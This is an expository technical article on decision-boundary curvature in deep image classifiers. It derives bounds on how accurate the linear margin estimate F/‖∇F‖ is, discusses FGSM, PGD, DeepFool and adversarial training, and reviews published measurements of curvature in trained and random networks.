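# Decision-boundary curvature and the validity of linear margin estimates

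## Distance to the decision boundary and its linear estimate

A deep classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes. It divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and its decision boundary is where regions of different classes meet. The distance from an input to this boundary is the size of the smallest change to the input that changes the network's answer. This distance matters most in the study of adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered, slightly and often invisibly, so that the network misclassifies them. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) used distances of this kind for another purpose, to predict how much worse a network would do on new data than on its training data.

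Nobody knows an efficient way to compute the distance exactly for a large network. The common shortcut is to treat the network as linear around the input and compute the distance to that linear function's boundary, which takes a few lines of algebra. This estimate can be badly wrong if the network's output curves between the input and the boundary.

### The margin

Given an input x, the network computes a score f_k(x) for each class k and picks the class with the highest score. The scores meant here are the logits, the numbers that come out of the last layer before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Let c be the correct class and j some rival. The logit gap is

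F_j(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x),

which is positive where c outscores j and zero where the two tie. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, define the decision boundary as the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are equal, and the margin of x as the length of the shortest displacement δ that carries x onto that set. One can also take a separate boundary for each pair of classes, as Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, do. For a correctly classified input the two definitions agree once one takes the minimum over rivals, because no class can overtake c without first tying with it.

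Length depends on the choice of norm. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate (such as a pixel value), and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Many papers use "margin" to mean the logit gap. Elsayed and colleagues point out that this output margin is easy to compute exactly for any network, while the margin in input space is not. The two can also change independently, since multiplying every logit by ten makes the output margin ten times larger without moving the boundary.

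The exact distance to the decision boundary is hard to compute in general. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) studies networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. It proves that deciding whether such a classifier has an adversarial example within a given radius of an input is NP-complete. Because a ReLU network can compute any Boolean formula, a method that always found adversarial examples would also find assignments that make the formula true, and no efficient way of doing that in general is known. Approximating the distance can also be hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, for ℓ1 distance and unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of about ln n of the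 true distance, where n is the number of neurons.

These are worst-case theorems, and Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that they chose their networks without considering how likely training is to produce them. Exact distances were also hard to compute in practice, at least in the early years. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) computed them for a handwritten-digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, at a time when exact verification could handle no more than a few hundred.

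### The linear estimate

Fix one rival and write F for the gap. The first-order Taylor expansion of F around x is

F(x + δ) ≈ F(x) + ∇F(x)ᵀδ,

where ∇F(x) is the gradient with respect to the input, not the weights. Now suppose that the expansion is exact. Then the boundary is a hyperplane, and δ reaches it when ∇F(x)ᵀδ = −F(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the left side cannot exceed ‖∇F(x)‖·‖δ‖ in size, so δ must be at least F(x)/‖∇F(x)‖ long. A step of just that length, taken straight down the gradient, does reach the hyperplane. So the linear margin estimate is

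F(x) / ‖∇F(x)‖,

that is, the score one has to remove divided by the fastest rate at which a small step removes it.

For other norms the argument is the same with Hölder's inequality in place of Cauchy–Schwarz; Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, write it out. If one measures δ in the ℓp norm, the gradient goes into the dual norm ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. An ℓ∞ distance therefore has the ℓ1 norm of the gradient in the denominator, and an ℓ1 distance has the ℓ∞ norm. With several rivals one computes the estimate for each and keeps the smallest:

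min over j ≠ c of F_j(x) / ‖∇F_j(x)‖_q.

Rescaling all the logits multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the estimate does not change, although the raw gap does. If the network misclassifies x, F_j(x) is negative for at least one rival class j, and Jiang and colleagues keep the sign to show that the point is on the wrong side of the boundary.

For example, suppose a classifier has two input coordinates and three classes with logits f_A = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, f_B = 0 and f_C = 2x₁ + 4x₂ − 12. At the point (3, 4) the scores are 20, 0 and 10, so the classifier predicts A. The gap between A and B is 20 and its gradient is (3, 4), with length 5, which gives a distance of 4. The nearest boundary point is (0.6, 0.8), where f_A is zero. The estimate is exact because the scores are linear. The distance is 20/7, or about 2.9, in the ℓ∞ norm and 20/4 = 5 in the ℓ1 norm. The gap between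 A and C is only 10, but its gradient is (1, 0), with length 1, so the distance is 10. The boundary with C, the second-highest class, is therefore much farther away than the boundary with B, the lowest. This is a reason for some caution about Jiang and colleagues' shortcut of considering only the second-highest class.

The formula ignores limits on the input. A pixel value cannot go below black or above white, and such limits can increase the distance to the nearest allowed boundary point but never reduce it. More seriously, F is not linear in a deep network, so the estimate is in general neither an upper nor a lower bound on the margin. Elsayed and colleagues nonetheless trained networks to make the estimate large, but shrinking the gradient at the data points can increase it without moving the boundary.

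### Three things called curvature

The literature uses "curvature" for at least three objects: the training loss, the logit gap and the decision boundary. The linear estimate concerns the logit gap, so it is best to start there.

The input Hessian H of F is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the input coordinates. For a direction v of length 1, vᵀHv is the rate at which the slope of F along v changes as one moves along v. If H is zero everywhere, F is linear and the estimate is exact. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) uses the size of H around the input to bound the robustness of a two-class classifier. The size of H alone is hard to interpret, because multiplying the logits by ten also multiplies H by ten. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) therefore proposes a normalized curvature, the norm of the Hessian divided by the norm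 of the gradient.

Many papers measure the Hessian of the loss instead. With two classes the usual cross-entropy loss is ℓ = log(1 + e^(−F)), and differentiating twice gives

∇²ℓ = σ(F)σ(−F)·∇F∇Fᵀ − σ(−F)·H, with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The first term remains when H is zero, so the loss curves even where the logit gap is linear. Both terms are also multiplied by σ(−F), which is about two billionths at a gap of 20. The loss is therefore nearly flat around an input that the network classifies with great confidence, even if the logit gap curves there. This makes loss curvature indirect evidence about the linear margin estimate, and weak evidence at such inputs.

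The boundary is a surface, and its curvature is a matter of geometry. Take a point z on it, with F positive on the side where the data point lies, and let n = ∇F(z)/‖∇F(z)‖ be the unit vector that points to that side. Let v be a unit vector tangent to the boundary at z. A curve that stays on the boundary and sets off along v has, up to second order, the form z + tv + ½κt²n, where κ is the curvature toward the data point. Put this into F and keep the terms in t². Since F is zero all along the curve, ½vᵀHv + ½κ‖∇F‖ = 0, and so

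κ = −vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖.

For example, when F(x) = R² − ‖x‖², the correct class lies inside a circle of radius R. Then H is −2 times the identity and ‖∇F‖ = 2R on the boundary, so κ = 1/R. The sign is positive because the boundary curves around the data. If the correct class lies outside the circle instead, κ = −1/R.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, state the same relation without the minus sign. Both conventions are valid, but exchanging the two classes in F flips the signs of H and the curvature, so a published claim of "positive" or "negative" curvature is hard to interpret without knowing which score was subtracted from which. In a space of d dimensions, the boundary has d − 1 independent tangent directions. The first principal direction is the tangent direction of greatest curvature, and each later one has the greatest curvature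 among the tangent directions perpendicular to those already chosen. The curvatures along these directions are the principal curvatures. To measure them, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, move each image to a nearby boundary point, average the Hessians of the score difference over those points, and take the eigenvectors of the average.

κ depends on how F bends along directions tangent to the boundary, but not along the normal, which is the direction in which the linear estimate extrapolates. For example, F(x) = e^(x₂) − 1 has the straight line x₂ = 0 as its boundary. A point at x₂ = 2 is at distance 2 from this line, but the linear estimate is 0.86. The estimate can therefore be wrong even when the boundary is flat. Curvature does not always make the estimate inaccurate, since the error also depends on how far the boundary departs from its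 tangent plane over the relevant distance.

### Networks made of flat pieces

Each unit in a ReLU network either passes its input on or outputs zero, and as long as no unit switches between these states, the whole network is a fixed linear map plus a constant. Croce and colleagues describe how this divides the input space into polytopes, called linear regions, on each of which the logits are exactly linear. The Hessian of F is therefore zero everywhere except on the walls between regions, where it does not exist. In the formula above, this means the boundary has zero curvature almost everywhere.

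A piecewise linear decision boundary bends only at its creases. The one-variable function F(t) = 1 − 0.1t − 0.9·max(0, t − 1) shows how a crease can affect the linear estimate. At t = 0 the gap is 1 and the slope is −0.1, so the estimated distance to the boundary is 10. But the slope drops to −1 at t = 1, and F reaches zero at t = 1.9. The second derivative at t = 0 is zero, so it can't be used to detect the error.

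Croce and colleagues prove that the estimate equals the true margin if it is no larger than the distance from x to the nearest wall of its linear region. In the example, the wall is at distance 1 and the condition fails. They also show, on small networks with one hidden layer, that ordinary training leaves the linear regions small, so the condition will often fail in practice.

One way out is to swap the ReLU for a smooth relative such as softplus, as in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), and then to use real second derivatives. This changes the network, however. The other way is to measure how much the gradient changes over a step one has chosen. For a unit direction z and a step length h, the finite-scale curvature is the size of

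(∇F(x + hz) − ∇F(x)) / h.

As h shrinks to zero, the quotient becomes the Hessian applied to z, wherever the Hessian exists. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) applies the same quotient to the loss but keeps h finite, because an infinitesimal measurement may pick up variations that are irrelevant to perturbations of the size an attacker uses. The quotient also takes little compute, since it needs only two gradients, while the full Hessian for the paper's images, which have 3,072 input values, has more than nine million entries.

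The measured curvature, however, depends on the step h. In the one-variable example it is 0 for any step shorter than 1, 0.6 for h = 1.5 and 0.3 for h = 3, and no single value is the correct one. A step much shorter than the distance to the boundary misses the bend, while a much longer one averages it over a longer distance or includes bends beyond the boundary. A curvature value for a ReLU network is therefore hard to interpret unless h is reported with it.

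### Attacks and adversarial training

The standard ways of finding adversarial examples also rely on linearization. The oldest in common use is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It maximizes the first-order expansion of the loss within a fixed ℓ∞ radius ε by moving every coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the loss, giving x + ε·sign(∇ℓ(x)). The method is exact for logistic regression because the loss, though curved, depends on the input only through a linear gap, so the best direction is the same everywhere.

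Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind, recomputing the gradient after each and moving the point back to the allowed radius whenever it strays outside. This lets PGD follow the surface as it bends, so it can succeed where FGSM's single straight step fails. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from up to 100,000 random points around the same image and got very similar final losses each time. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

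FGSM and PGD search for the worst point within a given radius, whereas *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) searches for the radius at which the class changes. The algorithm computes the linear estimate, taking the minimum over rival classes, steps to the boundary of the linearized network, and linearizes again at the new point, repeating until the class changes. Its first step is the linear margin estimate itself, and in the two-class case the procedure is a form of Newton's method for finding a root. Because it ends at a point of another class, the length of its total displacement is an upper bound on the margin, though the paper does not claim that the algorithm finds the minimum. Later steps correct a first step that is too short, as on F(x) = e^(x₂) − 1, but not one that is too long. On the kinked function, the first step goes to t = 10, far beyond the boundary at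 1.9, and the algorithm stops and returns 10 because the class has already changed.

Adversarial training runs such an attack at every training step to approximate the worst perturbation within the radius, and minimizes the loss on the perturbed inputs instead of the originals. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM on handwritten digits, and the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues used PGD. Their best network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, kept an accuracy of 46% under their strongest attacks. This figure is a robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and radius. It is an upper bound on the accuracy under the worst perturbations within that radius, since a stronger attack may cause more errors.

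## How curvature makes the linear estimate wrong

The linear estimate uses two measurements at the data point, the logit gap and the norm of its gradient. Any error comes from changes in the gradient between that point and the boundary. A limit on how fast the gradient can change therefore limits the error, and deriving the error limit takes little more than the quadratic formula.

### Bounds from both sides

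Let c = F(x) be the logit gap at a correctly classified input x, g = ‖∇F(x)‖ the norm of its gradient, and d = c/g the linear margin estimate, with norms and distances measured in ℓ2. Suppose every eigenvalue of the input Hessian of F lies between −M and M throughout the ball of radius 2d around x.

Now walk away from x in a straight line, along a unit vector v, and let φ(t) = F(x + tv) be the gap after a distance t. At the start φ is c and its slope is ∇F(x)ᵀv, which lies between −g and g. The slope changes at a rate of at most M. Integrating twice gives

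c + ∇F(x)ᵀv·t − ½Mt² ≤ φ(t) ≤ c + ∇F(x)ᵀv·t + ½Mt².

A lower bound on the distance has to hold in every direction, so we assume the worst case, where the slope starts at −g and the curvature reduces the gap as fast as M allows. Then φ(t) ≥ c − gt − ½Mt² in every direction. The right side stays positive until t = (√(g² + 2Mc) − g)/M, so no boundary point can be closer than that.

Any direction that reaches the boundary gives an upper bound on the distance to it. Moving a distance t directly down the gradient gives a gap φ(t) ≤ c − gt + ½Mt², where the last term is the most that curvature can add. This parabola reaches zero only if g² ≥ 2Mc. It first does so at t = (g − √(g² − 2Mc))/M, so the gap must reach zero at or before that distance.

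Both expressions become simpler with the number

e = 2Mc/g².

Multiplying each by its conjugate gives

2d / (1 + √(1 + e)) ≤ true distance ≤ 2d / (1 + √(1 − e)),

where the right-hand bound exists only if e is at most 1.

Take c = 2 and g = 4, so that the linear estimate is 0.5 whatever the curvature.

| M | e | True distance at least | True distance at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.477 | 0.528 |
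| 4 | 1 | 0.414 | 1.0 |
| 32 | 8 | 0.25 | no bound |

With M = 32 there may be no boundary. If s is the distance travelled down the gradient, the function F = 2 − 4s + 16s² has the right c, g and M, but it falls only to 1.75, at s = 0.125, and then rises, so it never reaches zero. The linear estimate is still 0.5. Tightening the bounds requires knowing more about F, because the parabolas c − gs − ½Ms² and c − gs + ½Ms² attain them exactly.

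*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) derives both bounds in closed form for any ℓp norm, with the gradient measured in the dual norm. The derivation requires only that ‖∇F(x + δ) − ∇F(x)‖ ≤ M‖δ‖ for every displacement δ. This is a weaker condition than a bound on the Hessian because it compares the gradient elsewhere only with the gradient at x. The smallest such M is the largest finite-scale curvature at x over all directions and step lengths.

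The derivation assumes a continuously differentiable network, but the same integration works for a ReLU network if x does not lie on a boundary between linear regions. For the piecewise linear function 1 − 0.1t − 0.9·max(0, t − 1), the linear estimate is 10 and the true distance is 1.9. The gradient changes by 0.9 at distance 1, so M = 0.9 and e = 180. The lower bound is then 1.38, which is correct but rather loose.

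*Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* gives the left-hand bound in another form. If K is the largest Hessian norm in a ball of radius R, the guaranteed distance is the smaller of R and c/(g + ½RK), and one picks the R that maximizes it. If K is the same for every R, the best R is the one at which the two are equal, and solving for it gives the same quadratic. This form is useful when the curvature varies, because a small ball may have a small K, although the guaranteed distance cannot exceed the ball's radius.

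With several rival classes, one computes the bounds for each logit gap, then takes the smallest lower bound and the smallest upper bound. The rival with the smallest linear estimate need not have the nearest boundary. Suppose one rival has d = 0.5 and e = 1, and another has d = 0.6 and e = 8. The first boundary is between 0.414 and 1.0 away and the second is at least 0.3 away, so either could be nearer.

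### What the number e measures

Over the distance d the gradient can change by at most Md. As a fraction of g, this is Mc/g², or e/2. So when e = 1, the gradient could change by half its length between the starting point and the linear estimate of the boundary. When e is small, both bounds differ from d by a fraction of about e/4, which is 5% for e = 0.2, as in the first row of the table.

Large curvature alone does not make the linear estimate inaccurate. With M = 32, c = 2 and g = 40, e is 0.08 and the estimate of 0.05 is right to within about 2%. With M = 0.8, c = 2 and g = 0.5, the curvature is forty times smaller, but e is 12.8. The estimate is now 4, but the distance is only guaranteed to be at least 1.7. The gradient is so small here that even a little curvature can have a larger effect than the gradient over the distance to the boundary.

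Multiplying all the logits by ten leaves e unchanged, because M and c each grow tenfold and g² grows a hundredfold. Changing the units of the input also leaves e unchanged. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) defines normalized curvature as the Hessian norm divided by the gradient norm. This ratio is also unaffected by scaling the logits, but it depends on the input units. Recording pixels on a scale of 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides it by 255 and multiplies the distance d by 255. When M is the Hessian norm, e is twice the product of normalized curvature and d, so the two changes cancel.

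The choice of measure can change which network looks more curved. Srinivas and colleagues trained several versions of the image classifier ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. A version with a penalty on the gradient norm had an average Hessian norm of 777 on test images, and a version built for low curvature had 1,144. Their normalized curvatures were in the opposite order, at 89 and 70 respectively, because the gradient penalty had also shrunk the gradients. These are measurements of the loss, so one cannot put them directly into e for the logit gap, but they show that a small Hessian may only reflect a small gradient.

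It is harder to say how often e is at most 1 in a trained network. Entesari and colleagues trained a six-layer CIFAR-10 network with a curvature penalty and could prove that e is at most 1, for at least one rival class, on 808 of the 10,000 test images. The network classified about 5,600 of the images correctly. Their M is a provable upper bound on the curvature and is probably well above the actual value, so e is likely to be at most 1 on more than 808 images.

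A value of e > 1 also does not prove that the estimate is bad or that the boundary is missing. Take the earlier example F = exp(x₂) − 1 at x₂ = 2, where the linear estimate is 0.86 instead of 2. Even if the curvature is measured only between the point and the boundary, where its maximum is about 7.4, 2Mc/g² is 1.7, so there is no upper bound on the distance even though the boundary exists. M is the largest curvature over the whole stretch, and F may be much less curved over most of it.

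The bounds also limit what one can conclude from a very small gradient. Hold c and M fixed and let g shrink towards zero. The linear estimate grows without limit, but the lower bound never exceeds √(2c/M), which is 1 when c = 2 and M = 4. The boundary can really be that close: F = 2 − 2s² has zero gradient at s = 0 and reaches zero at s = 1. An estimate of 1,000 at such a point would reflect nothing but the near-zero gradient. (Gradients can also be tiny because the training loss has saturated, which is a separate difficulty.)

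### Estimates that are too long and estimates that are too short

The sign of the curvature determines whether the estimate is too long or too short. If F has a negative second derivative along the walk down the gradient, the gap falls faster and faster and reaches zero before the distance d, so the estimate is too long. This is the more dangerous error because it makes the network appear more robust than it is. For F = 2 − 4s − 2s², the estimate is 0.5 and the boundary is at 0.414. If the second derivative is positive, the fall slows down and the estimate is too short along that line. For F = 2 − 4s + 2s², the estimate is also 0.5, but F does not reach zero until s = 1.

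Negative curvature along the gradient line shows that the estimate is too long, because the boundary then crosses that line at a distance less than d. But positive curvature along the line does not show that the estimate is too short, because the boundary may lie within distance d in another direction. To rule that out, we need to know that F does not curve downward in any direction.

Consider a classifier with two inputs and the gap

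F = 2(1 − x₁)² − 16x₂²

at the origin. Again c = 2, g = 4 and d = 0.5. The gradient points along the x₁ axis, where F curves upward and first reaches zero at distance 1. But F curves downward along x₂. The boundary consists of the two straight lines on which |1 − x₁| = √8·|x₂|, and the distance from the origin to each is 1/√(1 + 8), or 1/3. So the estimate is too long by half, although the curvature along the gradient would suggest that it is too short.

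*Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) proves separate bounds on the smallest and largest Hessian eigenvalues of networks with smooth activations. Treating the two separately also tightens the distance bounds here, because the lower bound on the distance depends only on how negative the eigenvalues can be, and the upper bound only on how positive. In the two-input example, the eigenvalues are 4 and −32, so the lower bound is 0.25, from the 32, and the upper bound is 1.0, from the 4. With a single M of 32, there would be no upper bound.

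A natural fix is to search along the line instead of extrapolating. In *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) follow the gradient direction at x until the gap first reaches zero. They adapt the bisection method because the gap may rise and fall several times along the line, and ordinary bisection could return a later zero. The result is a real boundary point, so its distance from x is an upper bound on the margin. This search removes any error from curvature along the line, but it cannot correct the direction. In the two-input example it returns 1.0, which is three times the true distance and worse than the linear estimate.

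DeepFool does no better in this example. The gradient on the x₁ axis always points along the axis, so the algorithm approaches the same point at distance 1. Brau and colleagues can bound the error of their search only within a certain distance of the boundary, a distance that depends on the classifier's first and second derivatives. When x is close to the boundary, the gradient's direction changes little between x and the closest boundary point.

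### A bound from the curvature of the loss

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove a related result for the loss as part of their argument for CURE, which penalizes curvature during training. The signs are reversed because an attacker wants to raise the loss, so upward curvature of the loss brings the boundary closer.

They consider two classes and an input x that the network classifies correctly. Misclassification begins when the loss ℓ reaches a threshold, which is log 2 for the usual cross-entropy loss. Let b be the threshold minus ℓ(x), that is, the amount by which the loss still has to rise. Let H be the Hessian of the loss at x, ν its largest eigenvalue, which they take to be non-negative, and u the corresponding eigenvector, of length 1. They then assume that the loss is exactly quadratic,

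ℓ(x + r) = ℓ(x) + ∇ℓᵀr + ½rᵀHr,

and ask for the length of the smallest perturbation r* that brings it to the threshold. Their Theorem 1 gives

(‖∇ℓ‖/ν)·(√(1 + 2νb/‖∇ℓ‖²) − 1) ≤ ‖r*‖ ≤ (|∇ℓᵀu|/ν)·(√(1 + 2νb/(∇ℓᵀu)²) − 1).

In the proof of the lower bound, α is the length of r*. Since r* brings the loss to the threshold, ∇ℓᵀr* + ½r*ᵀHr* is at least b. The first term is at most ‖∇ℓ‖α by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second is at most ½να² because ν is the largest eigenvalue. So ‖∇ℓ‖α + ½να² ≥ b, and α is at least the positive root of ‖∇ℓ‖α + ½να² = b, which is the left-hand expression.

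The upper bound comes from considering a perturbation αu, with the sign of u chosen so that ∇ℓᵀu is not negative. This perturbation raises the loss by α·∇ℓᵀu + ½να². Setting the increase equal to b and solving for α gives the right-hand expression. Since r* is the shortest perturbation that reaches the threshold, it cannot be longer than this one.

When ‖∇ℓ‖ = 1, b = 1, ∇ℓᵀu = 0.5 and ν = 1, the lower bound on the length of the smallest perturbation is √3 − 1, or 0.73, and the upper bound is 0.5·(√9 − 1) = 1.0. The linear estimate, b/‖∇ℓ‖, is also 1.0. The actual length depends on the remaining eigenvalues. With two inputs, there is only one other eigenvalue. If it is also 1, the length is 0.73, and if it is 0, the length is about 0.84. As it becomes more negative, the length approaches 1.0.

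The paper also gives a simpler but much weaker version, b/‖∇ℓ‖ − 2νb²/‖∇ℓ‖³ ≤ ‖r*‖ ≤ b/|∇ℓᵀu|. In the same example, it places the length between −1 and 2, and the lower bound is useless because a length can't be negative.

The left-hand side of the full theorem has the same form as the earlier lower bound, with ν in place of M. But M bounds the curvature throughout a ball, whereas ν describes it only at a single point. The theorem leaves out any change in the Hessian on the way to the boundary and all terms beyond the second order, so it is correct for quadratic functions but not guaranteed to hold for a real network.

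The theorem's lower bound can fail even for a linear classifier. Let the logit gap be linear, with value c = 2 at x and gradient norm g = 4, so that the true distance to the boundary is exactly 0.5. The cross-entropy loss at x is 0.127 and has to rise by 0.566 to reach the boundary. Its gradient has norm 0.477, and its largest Hessian eigenvalue is 1.68. The gradient is parallel to the top eigenvector, so the two bounds coincide at 0.58. The lower bound is therefore 17% larger than the true distance, because the loss curves more and more strongly as the gap shrinks. A linear estimate from the loss is worse, at 1.19. The linear estimate from the logit gap is exact, which is a good reason to use the gap.

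Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude from the theorem that lower curvature improves robustness if the other quantities stay fixed. The formula supports this, since both bounds fall as ν rises. But training rarely keeps them fixed. In the CIFAR-100 measurements of Srinivas and colleagues, adversarial training also cut the average norm of the loss gradient by more than half. The theorem alone is therefore not enough to conclude that a trained network is robust because of its lower curvature.

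The gap between the bounds depends on the angle between the gradient and u. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averaged the absolute cosine of this angle, which is 1 for parallel vectors, over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The average was 0.43 for an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 and 0.90 after the same network was fine-tuned on adversarial examples, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The researchers conclude that the bounds are approximately tight in practice.

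That seems reasonable for the fine-tuned network but optimistic for the original one. When ‖∇ℓ‖, b and ν all equal 1, the bounds are 0.73 and 0.78 for an alignment of 0.90, but 0.73 and 1.05 for an alignment of 0.43. As the curvature approaches zero, the ratio of the upper bound to the lower approaches 1 divided by the alignment, which is 1.1 for an alignment of 0.90 and 2.3 for 0.43.

The alignment also depends on the loss, not only on the logit gap. The Hessian of the two-class cross-entropy loss contains a ∇F∇Fᵀ term whose only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is the gradient direction, so even a perfectly linear gap would produce an alignment of 1. The rise from 0.43 to 0.90 may mean that the gap curves more along its gradient after fine-tuning, or that it curves less overall and this term has come to dominate. The average alignment is consistent with both explanations.

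### Why a flat boundary is not enough

The function e^(x₂) − 1 has a flat boundary and a poor linear estimate at x₂ = 2, but the estimate improves as the point approaches the boundary, and at a distance of 0.1 it is only 5% too short. The estimate does not improve this way for every function. Let s be the distance to a flat boundary, positive on the side of the correct class, and let F = s³. The gradient has norm 3s², so the linear estimate is s³/(3s²) = s/3, which is a third of the true distance at every point.

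Moving closer to the boundary does not help, because the gradient shrinks to zero there. M is 6s if measured only between the point and the boundary, so e = 2·6s·s³/(9s⁴) = 4/3 for every s. Newton's method and DeepFool converge slowly for the same reason. Each step covers a third of the remaining distance. DeepFool usually needs about three steps, according to Brau and colleagues, but here 30% of the original distance remains after three. Searching along the gradient line gives the exact answer, because the direction is right from the start.

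If s is the signed distance to the decision boundary, the classifiers F = s, F = s³ and F = √s (−√|s| for negative s) classify every input identically and have the same margins everywhere. Their linear estimates are s, s/3 and 2s, so the boundary alone doesn't determine whether the estimate is accurate.

Conversely, the estimate can be exact when the boundary is curved. Suppose the correct class occupies a disc of radius R and F = R − ‖x‖. The boundary is a circle and the Hessian is not zero, but the gradient has norm 1 everywhere except at the centre, so the estimate F/‖∇F‖ = R − ‖x‖ is exactly the distance to the circle. The estimate is exact because F falls at a constant rate along the line to the nearest boundary point and does not fall faster anywhere else.

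What has to be nearly linear, then, is F along the way to the boundary. One can make this precise without second derivatives. Let Δ be the largest linearization error of F, that is, the largest difference between F(x + δ) and F(x) + ∇F(x)ᵀδ, for displacements δ no longer than (c + Δ)/g. (The radius depends on Δ, so in practice one tries a value and checks that it is consistent.) Going straight down the gradient for a distance (c + Δ)/g takes the linear prediction to −Δ, so F itself has reached zero by then. At the nearest boundary point F is zero, so the linear prediction there is at most Δ, and a displacement shorter than (c − Δ)/g could not have brought it so low. Hence

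(c − Δ)/g ≤ true distance ≤ (c + Δ)/g.

The linear estimate is wrong by at most Δ/g, or Δ/c as a fraction of the estimate. For F = s³ at s = 1, the linear prediction at the boundary is 1 − 3 = −2, so the linearization error there is 2 and the true distance is (1 + 2)/3 = 1. For the kinked function, the linearization error at the boundary is 0.81, and the true distance is (1 − 0.81)/0.1 = 1.9. This argument applies to unmodified ReLU networks.

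*Neural Expansion* (2026) proves a lower bound on how far one can move from an input in a given direction before the class changes. The bound is (c − δ) divided by a measure of how fast the logits change in that direction, where δ is an upper bound on the linearization error. The measure adds up the changes in all the logits, not just the two that are competing, so the bound is lower than it needs to be.

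The paper also measures how far the linear approximation holds in different directions, using a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits. It counts the approximation as good while the predicted and actual values in the last hidden layer have a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. After training, the approximation held about three times as far in the directions the network was least sensitive to as in those it was most sensitive to. This result comes from one small network and concerns the hidden layer rather than the logit gap. However, short paths to the boundary usually run through the sensitive directions, while a random direction in a high-dimensional space consists mostly of insensitive ones. Testing linearity in random directions therefore probably makes the estimate look more accurate than it is.

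## How curved trained classifiers are near their data

The bounds on the linear estimate depend on M, the maximum rate at which the gradient of the logit gap changes on the way to the boundary. Most published measurements are of two quantities related to M, the curvature of the decision boundary at the point nearest to an image and the Hessian of the training loss at the image. By both measures, ordinarily trained networks are almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few, and adversarial training reduces the curvature in those few.

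### Networks with random weights

A network does not need training to have a curved boundary. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, studied wide networks whose weights and biases are random draws from normal distributions. The behaviour of such a network depends on a number χ₁, the average factor by which one layer multiplies the squared length of a small perturbation:

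χ₁ = σ² · E[φ′(√q · z)²].

Here σ² sets the variance of the weights, φ is the activation function, q is the value that the mean squared input to a neuron settles to after the first few layers, and z is a standard normal variable. Two nearby inputs become more alike from layer to layer if χ₁ is below 1 and drift apart if it is above 1, in which case the network is called chaotic.

Poole and colleagues placed a linear classifier on a network's last layer. Its decision boundary is a flat hyperplane in that layer, but in the input space it is the curved surface of all inputs that the network maps onto that hyperplane. In a simulated network with 1,000 hidden units per layer, they computed the four largest and four smallest principal curvatures of this surface. All eight grew exponentially in size with the number of layers between the surface and the classifier.

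This result is numerical, but a rough argument makes it plausible. A chaotic layer stretches small distances by about √χ₁, so going backward through the layer shrinks them by the same factor. Shrinking a shape by some factor multiplies its curvature by that factor, and these factors multiply across layers.

The eight curvatures are the extremes, so they don't show how the boundary curves in the hundreds of other directions. Random networks are only a baseline, because training could make the boundary flatter or more curved.

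### A few curved directions in trained networks

Fawzi and colleagues measured all the principal curvatures of the decision boundaries of two small convolutional networks, LeNet and Network in Network (NiN), trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 1,000 validation images, they computed the curvatures at the nearest boundary point and sorted them, then averaged the sorted lists across images. The large majority were close to zero, and a small number were clearly positive or negative.

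They then checked whether the boundary curves in the same directions near different images. They collected the directions of greatest curvature at 100 training images, extracted the directions these had in common, and measured the curvature along them at 1,000 validation images. The boundary was much more curved along the first shared directions than along random ones. The first few shared directions look like small, localized edge filters.

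These directions matter for robustness. The first 200 of them, out of 3,072 dimensions, span a subspace that contains 0.25 of the length of a random noise vector, which is the chance value √(200/3072). For adversarial perturbations, the fraction is 0.64 in LeNet and 0.60 in NiN, so about 41% and 36% of their squared length lies in 6.5% of the dimensions. For the difference between two natural images, the fraction is only about 0.10, or 1% of the squared length, so going from one photograph to another mostly avoids the curved directions. LeNet also misclassified far more images with noise added inside the subspace than with the same amount added outside it.

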